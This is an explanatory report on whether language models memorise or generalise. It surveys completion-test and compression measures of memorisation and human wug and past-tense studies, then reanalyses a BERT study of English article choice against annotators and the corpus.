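# Memorisation or generalisation in language models: tests that compare model output with human annotators and with the corpus

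## What it means for a language model to memorise or to generalise

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the text around them. Nobody programs English grammar into it, yet its output is nearly always grammatical. A model that correctly writes "the dog" rather than "a dog" may be repeating a sentence from its training corpus, the body of text it learned from. It may instead be reproducing how often those words occur together in the corpus, following the pattern of similar sentences, or applying something like a rule. Repeating a stored sentence is memorisation in the plain sense, and applying a rule is the clearest case of generalisation. Using word frequencies or similar sentences falls somewhere in between.

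One way to tell memorisation from generalisation is to give the same test items to a model and to annotators (people paid to answer them), and check whether the model's answers are closer to the annotators' choices or to the word counts in the corpus. Researchers have done this with the articles (such as "a" and "the") chosen by BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and with several other points of English. The conclusion to draw from closer agreement with the annotators depends on what each explanation predicts.

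### How a language model learns from text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the usual steps. Software splits the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words, though it breaks rarer words into pieces. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100, which add information from the surrounding tokens to each list. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

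Language models are commonly trained on one of two tasks. A masked model fills in words hidden from a sentence, using the text on both sides. A next-word (autoregressive) model predicts the next word from only the text so far. In both cases, training changes the model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so that the model would give the actual word a slightly higher probability next time. Storing the sentence and learning a general rule can both raise this probability, and the training objective does not distinguish between them.

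Suppose a tester hides the article before the second "dog" in "We saw a dog in the garden. The dog was barking". A masked model might give "the" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.02, with the rest spread over words like "our" and "one". A next-word model has to predict the article before it sees the noun, so the tester can instead compute the probability of the whole text with each article, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words, and compare the two products.

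Researchers call this first, general stage pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. Chang and Bergen leave fine-tuned models out of their survey because fine-tuning can make a model depend on accidental cues in the task data and lose some of the syntax it had learned. Fine-tuning also makes an answer harder to trace, since the answer may come from the fine-tuning examples rather than the pre-training text.

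### Four explanations of a correct article

English speakers mostly use "a" when they first mention a dog and "the" once the listener knows which dog they mean. Suppose a model correctly fills the gap above with "the".

If a model predicts a word through verbatim memorisation, its training corpus contained that exact passage and its parameters store enough of the passage to reproduce the word. This explanation applies only to memorised passages, so it can't be used to predict the model's output on any others.

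Frequency matching needs only counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words ("the dog" is a bigram and "saw the dog" a trigram). If a corpus contains "the dog" 300 times and "a dog" 100 times, a model that matches bigram frequencies will make "the" three times as likely as "a" before "dog", whatever the sentence is about. Longer n-grams include more of the context, but most of the long word sequences in a new sentence do not occur in the corpus, so the prediction has to rely on shorter ones. An invented noun such as "wug" has no bigram count, so the prediction can use only the fact that "the" is more common than "a" in English generally. Many developers do not release their training text, so researchers often count n-grams in a different, public collection (a proxy corpus) and hope that the frequencies are similar.

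In exemplar-based generalisation, also called analogy, the answer for a new case comes from the stored cases it most resembles. On this view, people find a robin more bird-like than a chicken because it resembles more of the birds they have stored, and they don't need a definition of "bird" (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026, *Exemplars in Disguise*). Similarly, the choice of "a" or "the" before "dog" would come from remembered passages such as "They met a man at the station. The man was lost."

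A rule might be to use "the" for a thing already mentioned. Because this rule doesn't depend on the noun, it applies equally to "dog" and to an invented word such as "wug".

| | Sentence from the training corpus | New sentence, familiar words | Sentence with an invented noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Correct | No prediction | No prediction |
| Frequency matching | The article that is commoner with those words | The article that is commoner with those words | The article that is commoner overall |
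| Exemplar-based generalisation | Correct | Correct if similar stored sentences agree | Correct if similar stored sentences agree, less surely for an odd word |
| Rule | Correct, unless the sentence is an exception | Correct | Correct, as firmly as for a familiar noun |

The table's rows overlap more than they appear to. Frequency matching with n-grams as long as a sentence amounts to verbatim memorisation. An exemplar model that measures similarity only by whether the noun has come up before will behave exactly like the rule. Even when researchers have written rules and exemplar comparison as programs and fitted both to the same data on invented words, the two often make the same predictions.

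In the dog example, all four explanations can predict "the", so a correct answer doesn't show which explanation is right. An item is more useful when the explanations predict different words. In "Every star is a sun to its own planets", bigram frequency favours "the", because "the sun" is far more common than "a sun", while a rule based on what the reader can already identify predicts "a".

### Measuring word-for-word memorisation

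Verbatim memorisation is the easiest of the four to measure. The standard method is a completion test, in which researchers give the model the first half of a passage and check whether it produces the second half exactly. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) prompted the model with the first 25 tokens of a 50-token passage and had it produce the other 25, always taking its most probable next token.

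Passing this test does not prove that the model stored the passage. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected the passages that these models completed, deleted every exact copy from the corpus, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these passages had near-duplicates left in the corpus, others overlapped with shorter fragments, and a few kinds were predictable, such as a sequence that counts upwards. When the filter also removed passages that overlapped only in part, the figure fell to about 1%, so most of the surviving completions probably came from leftover near-copies rather than generalisation.

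Retraining of this kind gives the most direct definition available, counterfactual memorisation: how much better a model does on a passage when the passage was in its training data than when it was not. Unfortunately it requires new models for each passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper substitute that needs only the finished model. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by", continued with "John Doe". A model may give that continuation a high probability because it stored the sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name anyway. Write p for the prompt and s for the continuation. The passage counts as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

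$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

Here P(s) is the average probability of the continuation after 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data. The threshold m sets how likely the continuation has to be, and the threshold n sets how many times more likely it has to be after its own prompt than after a random one. (This n is unrelated to n-grams.) The ratio is 2.9 for "and is a tributary to Saginaw Bay" and 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club".

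In the largest OPT and Llama models (two families of next-word models from Meta), 55% to 90% of the passages that count as memorised by the first condition alone fail the second. Even in a set of passages that each occur exactly once in the training data, about 40% fail it. On 50 passages for which Tiwari and colleagues could do the retraining, their ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, which is reasonable for a shortcut, but the ratio can still be wrong about any single passage. The threshold n also has to be set separately for each model.

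Another gap in the metric is that it discounts continuations that are likely after any prompt, but not those that follow from the particular prompt. "Eleven, twelve, thirteen" is very likely after "eight, nine, ten" and very unlikely after a random prompt, so it can get a high ratio even if the model has not stored that particular passage. Behaviour that follows a rule depends on the context, so it may look like memorisation by this measure.

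Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, approach the problem through compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to write that text down with the model's help, and the saving measures how much information the model holds about it. Some of the saving reflects general knowledge. A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored them, or it may have done the sum. So Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, which stands in for knowledge of how such text arises in general. What the model saves beyond the reference is "unintended memorisation", in practice roughly

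$$\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

for a text x, or zero if the reference model predicts x at least as well. The remainder of the saving counts as generalisation.

To measure how much a model can memorise, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and enlarged the dataset until the total stored stopped growing. GPT-style models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, the models memorised until that capacity was full, after which unintended memorisation declined and generalisation began. The later version, *How much can language models memorize?*, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praise the theory and call the 3.6-bit figure a "bold claim".

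The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels in place of random text, and the fit gives about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both results are what training achieved under particular conditions, and neither is an upper limit for transformers in general.

### Why little copying does not show a rule

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. The training corpora in Chang and Bergen's survey ranged from roughly 15 gigabytes to 5 terabytes of raw text. Even with compression, a model of that size cannot store most of such a corpus word for word, and the correct sentences it writes are usually not copies.

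A model that rarely reproduces its training text has not necessarily learned a rule. It may have stored counts, which take far less space than text. The fact that "dog" takes "the" three times out of four fits in a few bits, however many million sentences it sums up. A program that picked each word according to how often it followed the previous one in the corpus would almost never match the corpus for 25 tokens in a row, so it would show almost no memorisation on a completion test. Yet it could not keep track of whether a dog had been mentioned before. An exemplar model could score just as low if it used its stored sentences only for comparison and never printed one.

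The compression measure has the same limit as the completion test. It counts whatever the reference model also predicts as generalisation, and a good reference model predicts word frequencies very well. "Generalisation" in the sense of Morris and colleagues therefore includes frequency matching, analogy and rules. Their measure helps to identify verbatim memorisation but doesn't distinguish between these other three explanations.

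### The same question about people

Psychologists debated whether children memorise or generalise long before language models existed. In 1958, Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* reported a test with invented words. A child saw a picture of a bird-like creature and heard "This is a wug", then saw two of them and had to finish the sentence "There are two". Berko reasoned that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but nobody can have memorised "gutches". Of the children, aged four to seven, 91% produced "wugs". Only 36% produced "gutches" or "tasses" and 28% "nizzes", although 91% could say "glasses", so what they had learned was narrower than the adult rule. An invented word rules out a memorised answer, but people can still answer by analogy with words they know. Asked for the past tense of "gling", 75% of adults said "glang" or "glung", on the pattern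 of "sang" and "clung", and almost no child did.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland argued that such behaviour needs no stored rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, which has a regular shape that a rule can describe, although no part of the hive contains that rule. Their small neural network learned to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, using one set of connection weights for both regular and irregular verbs. When tested on 72 regular verbs that were not in its training data, it gave the right form as its only strong response for 48, and for another 12 the right form competed with a wrong one. Some errors were stranger than any child's, such as "membled" for "mailed". Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network failed at its own task and could learn rules found in no human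 language, and that the evidence favoured mental rules. Pinker's side came to defend two mechanisms, a rule system and a memory for words. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, the two-mechanism account implies that children acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it uniformly, while the single-network account implies that they acquire it gradually and apply it unevenly. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), reviewing the debate after 25 years, found it unclear who had won.

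Many researchers now hold that people both memorise and generalise. Houghton and Kapatsinski describe a range of these hybrid accounts, in which speakers store particular forms and phrases and also have general knowledge built up from them. Very frequent irregular forms like "went" survive because speakers store them whole, and there is evidence that speakers retrieve some frequent regular forms whole as well. Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a network at all, because part of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the rule inside the weights. It is less serious for tests of behaviour, which can still measure how far a model's answer for a word depends on that word's own record in the corpus and how far it depends on the group of words it belongs to.

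Memorisation and generalisation can both contribute to the use of articles. An English speaker very likely has "in the morning" stored as a whole phrase, but can also put the right article before a newly coined noun. A language model may combine memorisation and generalisation in quite different proportions from a speaker, and these proportions may differ between articles, word order and word endings, so each regularity needs its own measurement.

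## How BERT's choice of English articles was compared with annotators and with the corpus

Tayyar Madabushi, Divjak and Milin (2022), in *Abstraction not Memory*, compared the articles that BERT chose for gaps in English text with native speakers' choices and with the articles in the original text. Where the speakers all agreed, BERT's choices matched theirs more often than they matched the original text. The researchers took this as evidence that BERT had learned something general about articles and not just memorised them.

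### Why articles suit the test

Native speakers choose articles easily, but linguists can't fully explain how. Roughly one word in five in English is a noun, and most nouns require a choice between "a", "the" and no article. Linguists often count the absence of an article as a third article, the zero article, as in "Tigers are magnificent animals". Children make few mistakes with articles from an early age, but adults whose first language has no articles make many. Divjak, Romain and Milin (2023) point out in *From their point of view* that teaching grammars disagree about how to describe the system and rely on long lists of particular uses.

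In their own account, the main factor is hearer knowledge, meaning whether the speaker assumes the listener can tell which thing the noun refers to. The listener may know this because someone has already mentioned the thing, everybody knows about it ("the sun"), or something else implies it. In one of their passages, a narrator sits down in a doorway crying, and a sentence later "the tears subsided". Nobody had mentioned tears, but crying implies them. A second property is specificity. "Somebody I know bought a bike" is about a particular bike, while "I want good shoes for winter" isn't about any particular shoes.

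Divjak and colleagues marked these properties by hand in 2,200 passages of written and spoken English, along with simpler ones such as whether the noun was plural. "The" occurred 938 times with something the listener knew about and only 34 times with something new. The figures for "a" were 3 and 722. They used a program to build a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to one of the three articles. The first question is whether the listener knows the thing. If the listener knows it and it is specific, the article is "the". If the listener doesn't know it, plural nouns get no article, singular countable nouns get "a", and uncountable nouns mostly get no article. With set phrases such as "take advantage of" left out, the tree gave the right article for 94.6% of 1,768 examples.

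This comes close to a rule, but someone has to judge from each passage what the listener knows before the tree gives any answer. The words next to the gap often don't determine the article. This is useful for a test of memorisation because a program that only counted short word sequences should do badly. But in a large corpus of online news, for example, about nine in ten uses of "general population" have "the" in front, so frequency alone would give the right answer there.

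### How far speakers agree about articles

Speakers also have some freedom in choosing an article. Romain, Hanzlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Ruled by Construal?*, measured how much. They removed 171 articles (including zero articles) from 12 online texts and asked 181 native speakers to fill the gaps in four texts each, so that about 60 people answered each gap. For every gap they calculated the entropy of the answers:

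$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose article i. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same article and about 1.58 when the three articles are chosen equally often. All 61 people who saw "Another sent … army of male students" chose "an", which gives an entropy of 0. For the gap at the start of another text, "… free-school advocate and journalist, Toby Young", 24 of 59 people chose "the", 20 chose "a" and 15 chose no article, which gives an entropy of 1.56.

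Annotators agreed more about specific things (average entropy 0.54) than non-specific ones (about 0.75). They had more room for choice when the article depended on whether the hearer already knew of the thing. One text mentioned "an alleged Remainer bias in academia", meaning a bias towards staying in the European Union. When the article was removed, 46% chose "the" and 37% chose "an". Both are correct, but "the" implies that the reader has already heard of the bias, while "an" introduces it as new.

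In 29 of the 171 gaps, the article annotators chose most often was not the one in the original text. A text about accents in films had no article before "villains" in "villains were given foreign accents", but 61% of annotators added "the". The original wording was also correct, but it was one person's choice, and a model can differ from it while agreeing with most other speakers. Researchers can therefore compare a model with speakers and with the corpus separately.

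### An earlier comparison with Russian verbs

Divjak had worked on a comparison of this kind before BERT existed. In *Machine Meets Man*, Divjak, Dąbrowska and Arppe (2016) studied six Russian verbs that all translate as "try". Their model was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that gave each verb a probability based on 18 properties of the sentence, such as its tense and whether the subject was human. They trained it on about 1,300 corpus sentences, kept another 60 out of the training data, and asked 134 Russian speakers to choose the missing verb in those 60.

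The model's most probable verb was the original one in 23 of the 60 sentences, and the average speaker chose the original verb in about 28. Random guessing would get about 10. The scores look low because the researchers deliberately included many sentences that allow several of the verbs. The speakers' most popular verb matched the original in 35 sentences, so they did better as a group than as individuals.

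The model had no information about how common each verb is in Russian, because its training set contained similar numbers of most of them. When Divjak and colleagues adjusted its predictions for the verbs' frequencies, its score rose to 28, level with the average speaker. The model chose the speakers' favourite verb over the original one in two sentences before the adjustment and nine after it. Divjak and colleagues argued that the original verb in those nine was unusual or out of date, and that the speakers' choice should count as correct. So a much simpler model than BERT could also match speakers where they differed from the corpus, though mainly after the researchers had added word frequencies.

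The Russian study also gives a reason not to assume that similar answers come from similar knowledge. The researchers built 134 more models, each with a different random selection of 18 sentence properties. These scored between 18 and 27, with an average of 23, so models that relied on different information gave answers of about the same quality. Divjak and colleagues think that people, too, may speak in broadly similar ways with different grammars in their heads.

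They suggested a stricter standard than the overall score. If a model relies on the same criteria as speakers, it should give one option a clearly higher probability where speakers agree, and several options similar probabilities where speakers differ. The BERT study follows part of this suggestion by sorting its test items by how many annotators agreed, but it uses only BERT's final choice, not its probabilities.

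### The design of the BERT experiment

The text came from the British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of written and spoken British English. A script first used a fixed set of rules to insert a symbol for the zero article, which ordinary text doesn't mark. Each example had three sentences, with one article missing from the middle one, as in "Denison produced … radical proposal". The other two gave some of the context that hearer knowledge depends on.

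Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label every token in the passage as "A", "The", "Zero" or "O", with "O" for anything that isn't an article. BERT was pre-trained to fill gaps, but it couldn't mark the zero article that way because its pre-training had included no symbol for it. The 150,000 training examples came from the BNC and contained about 135,000 cases of "the", 60,000 of "a" or "an" and 146,000 zero articles. The correct label was always the article in the corpus. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the examples, because with more passes BERT soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, did worse even after six epochs.

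The experiment used two sizes of BERT. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues used the smaller one, BERT Base (110 million parameters), to select about 2,500 test examples. They picked the examples so that BERT Base had got about 30% of them wrong, to make sure that the test included difficult cases. They then tested BERT Large (340 million parameters), which had been fine-tuned in the same way.

The paper's only ordinary accuracy figure is for BERT Base on a development set of 30,000 separate examples, used to compare training runs. Its F1 score was about 0.894 in each of ten runs. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The score suggests that BERT Base gets about one article in ten wrong in ordinary text, so the test set contains roughly three times the usual share of items it finds hard. The paper gives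 no such figure for BERT Large or the annotators. It also doesn't explain how the researchers kept the test items separate from the 150,000 training examples.

The annotators were 108 native speakers of British English. The researchers recruited them online and paid each £3.75 for about 160 items. They saw the same three sentences as BERT and chose between "a/an", "the" and "zero". Anyone who failed one of four easy control questions could not continue, because in a pilot study people who failed one did little better than chance on the rest. Nearly 2,400 of the items received the planned five answers.

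For each item, four of the five annotators formed a group, and their most popular article counted as the group's choice. The fifth was the control annotator, whose choices gave a baseline for how well one more person would match the group, BERT and the corpus. All four members of the group agreed on 984 items, and three of them agreed on 886. On another 168, two agreed and the other two each chose something different. The researchers left about 350 items out of the analysis by level of agreement because the group had split two against two, so no single article was the most popular.

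In this experiment, "the corpus" means the article that the original speaker or writer used in each gap or, for the zero article, the symbol that the script inserted. Nobody counted how often the words around the gap occur together in the BNC or in BERT's pre-training text.

### The phi coefficient

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues did not want to rely on accuracy when more than one article is often acceptable. They measured agreement with the phi coefficient, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, and calculated it separately for each article. For "the", every answer becomes a yes or a no, depending on whether it was "the" or something else. Here is an invented example with 100 gaps:

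| | Annotators chose "the" | Annotators chose another article |
|---|---|---|
| BERT chose "the" | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| BERT chose another article | c = 10 | d = 40 |

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{1600 - 100}{2500} = 0.6$$

BERT and the annotators match in 80 of the 100 gaps, and phi is 0.6. Phi is lower than the share of matches because some matches would happen by chance. Suppose BERT and the annotators each chose "the" in 90 gaps, with both choosing it in 81 and neither in 1. They would match in 82 gaps, but phi would be 0, because two people who each put "the" in 90 gaps at random would match about as often.

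### Results by level of agreement

The table gives phi for each pair that the main argument depends on. "Annotators" means the choice of the group of four.

| Items | Pair | "the" | "a/an" | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,384) | BERT and annotators | 0.580 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| | BERT and corpus | 0.631 | 0.658 | 0.731 |
| | Annotators and corpus | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Four agree (984) | BERT and annotators | 0.810 | 0.869 | 0.792 |
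| | BERT and corpus | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| | Annotators and corpus | 0.787 | 0.822 | 0.767 |
| Three agree (886) | BERT and annotators | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.626 |
| | BERT and corpus | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.719 |
| | Annotators and corpus | 0.469 | 0.554 | 0.639 |
| Two agree (168) | BERT and annotators | 0.227 | 0.468 | 0.390 |
| | BERT and corpus | 0.501 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| | Annotators and corpus | 0.280 | 0.344 | 0.403 |

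Across all items, BERT's choices of "the" were closer to the corpus (0.631) than to the annotators (0.580). The difference was larger for the zero article, and the two figures were almost the same for "a/an". BERT also matched the corpus better than the annotators did for all three articles. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues therefore say that BERT outperforms humans at the task, meaning that it is better at recovering the original article.

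On the 984 items where all four annotators agreed, BERT matched the annotators better than it matched the corpus, the reverse of the overall result. For "the", it scored 0.810 with the annotators and 0.738 with the corpus. The corresponding scores were 0.869 and 0.777 for "a/an", and 0.792 and 0.755 for the zero article. On these items the annotators were also better than BERT at recovering the original article, scoring 0.787 to BERT's 0.738 for "the". BERT's overall advantage over people therefore comes from the items on which the annotators disagreed.

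When only three annotators agreed, BERT again matched the corpus more closely than it matched the annotators. Its scores with the corpus and the annotators were 0.605 and 0.545 for "the", 0.639 and 0.617 for "a/an", and 0.719 and 0.626 for the zero article. When only two annotators agreed, BERT's score for "the" fell to 0.227 with the annotators but was still 0.501 with the corpus. The exact figures for this group are less certain because it had only 168 items.

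Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues attribute BERT's high agreement with the corpus on the zero article to the script that inserted the zero articles by fixed rules. A neural network can easily learn such rules from 146,000 labelled cases, whereas the annotators had only the instructions and an example or two. The results for "the" and "a/an" are more informative, because there the corpus label is a word that someone wrote or said.

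### From agreement to abstraction

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues had expected BERT's choices to be closer to the corpus than to the annotators' choices, however much the annotators agreed with each other. Fine-tuning trained BERT only to give the article in the corpus, and its training used none of the annotators' answers. If BERT had memorised how the corpus uses articles, its choices should match the corpus better than they match the annotators' intuitions.

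The items on which all four annotators agreed are evidence against the idea that BERT copied the corpus and made occasional random mistakes. When the annotators and the corpus have the same article, BERT's answer matches both or neither. The difference between its two scores therefore comes almost entirely from items where all four annotators chose one article and the original text had another. On those items, BERT tended to choose the annotators' article, whereas such a model would match the corpus more often than the annotators.

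At its strongest, the argument is that a model can agree with people where they differ from its training corpus only if it has learned something more general than the corpus's individual choices. The annotators did not write the BNC passages and BERT never saw their answers, so they must share knowledge of how English articles work. The change at lower levels of agreement fits this account. When all four speakers give the same answer, the context probably determines the article, and general knowledge of English is enough to find it. When they disagree, more than one article is possible based on general knowledge, and BERT can follow the usual choice in similar BNC passages.

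Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that BERT has a "high level generalised representation of article use" that is distinct from memorisation and resembles human intuition. They leave it to future work to examine what this representation contains and to compare BERT's confidence with the annotators' agreement. More recent evidence from German gives less support to the idea that models follow a strict rule. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) adjusted the parameters of BERT-type and other models to change the article for one combination of gender and case. They found that articles in grammatically unrelated combinations often shifted too, and take this as a sign of partly memorised associations.

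## What agreement with annotators can and cannot show

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues compared BERT's choices with the vote of four annotators and with the choice of a single writer in the corpus. A vote is more reliable than a single choice, and this difference alone can make even a model with no rule for articles look closer to people than to the corpus. The calculations below and the re-reading of the published tables are new to this report.

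### What a disagreement with the corpus means

If BERT had memorised every passage in its fine-tuning data, it would reproduce the writer's article in each one, however unusual. For a new passage, it would have no memorised article to reproduce and would have to find one some other way. The expectation that a memorising model should match the corpus better than the annotators therefore makes sense only for passages in the training data. The test passages were meant to be new, so a mismatch between BERT's article and the writer's is not a failure of recall.

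Even without annotators, BERT's success on new passages rules out verbatim memorisation of the answers. The annotators' answers could only help to decide whether BERT matches frequencies, generalises from exemplars or follows a rule, but all three often lead to the article that is usual in the context.

The writer's article is also often just one of several correct answers, as Romain and colleagues found. Lee, Tetreault and Chodorow (2009), in *Human Evaluation of Article and Noun Number Usage*, removed a noun phrase from each of 368 sentences and showed two native speakers the five sentences before it. The speakers judged which of five forms would fit ("stone", "a stone", "the stone", "stones" or "the stones") and marked the most likely. The forms they marked included the writer's own in 72% of cases for one speaker and 83% for the other, and about half the time the speakers accepted more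 than one form. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier test on prepositions, in which judges compared a program's choice with the writer's wherever the two differed and found the program's as good or better in 28% of cases.

### Why a vote is easier to match than a writer

A single writer sometimes uses the less usual article, but four annotators rarely all choose it in the same gap. A model that always gives the usual article will therefore match a unanimous vote more often than it matches the writer.

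A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each gap allows two articles, and a predictor always gives the one that writers use more often. Each annotator and each writer independently chooses that article with a probability of 0.95 in half the gaps (the easy ones) and 0.60 in the other half (the hard ones).

In an easy gap, all four annotators choose the usual article with a probability of 0.95⁴ = 0.8145, and all four choose the unusual one with a probability of 0.05⁴, which is almost zero. In a hard gap, the corresponding figures are 0.60⁴ = 0.1296 and 0.40⁴ = 0.0256. Among the unanimous votes, the predictor's share of matches is

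$$\frac{0.8145 + 0.1296}{0.8145 + 0.1296 + 0.0256} = 0.974$$

About 84% of these unanimous votes come from easy gaps and 16% from hard ones. The writer therefore uses the usual article, and so matches the predictor, in 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 89.4% of cases. The predictor is 8 percentage points closer to the annotators than to the corpus, although it was trained only on writers' text.

When the annotators split three to one, the majority chooses the usual article with a probability of 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.1715 in an easy gap and 4 × 0.60³ × 0.40 = 0.3456 in a hard one. It chooses the unusual article with probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.1536. The predictor matches the majority in

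$$\frac{0.1715 + 0.3456}{0.1715 + 0.3456 + 0.0005 + 0.1536} = 0.770$$

of these cases. Now only 25.6% of the gaps are easy, so it matches the writer in 0.256 × 0.95 + 0.744 × 0.60 = 69.0%. The annotators are still ahead. Noise of this kind explains why BERT was closer to the annotators when they all agreed, but it doesn't explain the switch to the corpus when they did not.

The switch appears if we also assume that writers are more consistent than annotators in the hard gaps. Suppose writers choose the usual article there 90% of the time, while annotators stay at 60%. The predictor matches the vote as often as before, but it now matches the writer in 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.90 = 94.2% of gaps with unanimous votes and 0.256 × 0.95 + 0.744 × 0.90 = 91.3% of gaps with three-to-one splits.

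| Annotators | Predictor matches the vote | Predictor matches the writer (60% in hard gaps) | Predictor matches the writer (90% in hard gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 97.4% | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Three agree | 77.0% | 69.0% | 91.3% |

The last column shows both parts of BERT's pattern without assuming that the predictor uses a rule. The predictor could get the usual article from a table of counts for each kind of context, from similar stored sentences or from a rule. Because the percentages are not phi coefficients, the example reproduces only the direction of BERT's results, not their size.

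The annotators may have been less consistent than the writers, partly because they worked quickly. They took 42 minutes on average to answer about 160 items, or roughly 16 seconds to read three sentences and choose. Someone reading that fast may miss a cue that BERT can use. For the zero article, a script supplied the "writer's" answers, so they were very consistent. The writers also knew the rest of the text, which would make their choices less ambiguous to them, but this is a weaker reason because BERT saw only the same three sentences as the annotators.

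Other experiments show the same effect of voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated sources that described a fictional world. Each source had 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. Abreu and colleagues describe their score as the percentage of facts the model has memorised, so a model can recover a consensus from noisy text by memorising. *Transcendence* (2024), a study of transformers trained on chess games, likewise explains that a model can beat the players it learned from because it implicitly takes a majority vote over their moves.

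On the unanimous items, BERT and the annotators also agreed more closely than any other pair. This is less impressive than it looks, because *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports a similar result from very simple simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items yes or no at random, with a probability that depended on one number. A logistic regression learned from 1,000 of these labels and then labelled 100 new items. Its agreement with each annotator, measured by kappa (like phi, a score that allows for chance), averaged about 0.35, while the two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.16. The regression's agreement was higher because it always gave the more probable label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one.

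Using the annotators' majority vote raises the agreement score further. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge rated the same 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with the majority of the four, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. Comparing the 0.73 with the judge's agreement with some other single rater would have made the judge seem to have a special affinity with the group.

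### One annotator against one writer

The article study contains the data for a more even comparison, because the control annotator, like the writer, is a single person.

| Items | Pair | "the" | "a/an" | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BERT and corpus | 0.631 | 0.658 | 0.731 |
| | BERT and control | 0.488 | 0.573 | 0.514 |
| | Vote of four and control | 0.490 | 0.578 | 0.515 |
| Four agree | BERT and corpus | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
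| | BERT and control | 0.645 | 0.721 | 0.621 |
| | Vote of four and control | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Three agree | BERT and corpus | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.719 |
| | BERT and control | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| | Vote of four and control | 0.456 | 0.581 | 0.542 |
| Two agree | BERT and corpus | 0.501 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| | BERT and control | 0.269 | 0.338 | 0.283 |
| | Vote of four and control | 0.204 | 0.256 | 0.323 |

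BERT's output is closer to the corpus than to the control annotator's choices for every article and at every level of agreement, including the unanimous items. The study's main result disappears when a single annotator replaces the vote.

A defender of the study could attribute the low scores to haste among annotators in general, though not to one careless person, because each participant answered only a small part of the test and many different people served as the control. The tables support this. On the unanimous items, the group's choices matched the original writer's more closely than the control annotator's for all three articles (0.787 against 0.713 for "the"). Neither the writer nor the control belonged to the group, so the control's answers were probably noisier than the writer's. This difference favours the corpus in the comparison with BERT, much as the vote favoured the annotators.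 It also makes the worked example's assumption about writers more plausible.

Since the two targets differ in noise, it's better to compare how well BERT and the vote each predict the same target, the control annotator. Any carelessness by the control then lowers both scores. Across all items, BERT does almost as well as the vote of the four people: 0.488 against 0.490 for "the", 0.573 against 0.578 for "a/an", and 0.514 against 0.515 for the zero article. This is arguably the best evidence in the tables that BERT has learned which article English speakers usually choose. The vote does better on the unanimous items, partly because selecting them selects the items where the vote is least noisy.

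Still, a model could predict a new person's choices as well as four people do by matching frequencies. BERT's fine-tuning data contained about 341,000 articles that writers had chosen or the script had inserted, so a model that learned the usual choice from them had something like a very large vote to draw on.

### Test items that BERT Base got wrong

The way Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues selected their test items may also have lowered BERT's agreement with the corpus. BERT Base chose a different article from the writer in about 30% of the items, compared with 10% in ordinary text. BERT Large has a similar design and the same fine-tuning, so it probably differs from the writer on many of the same items.

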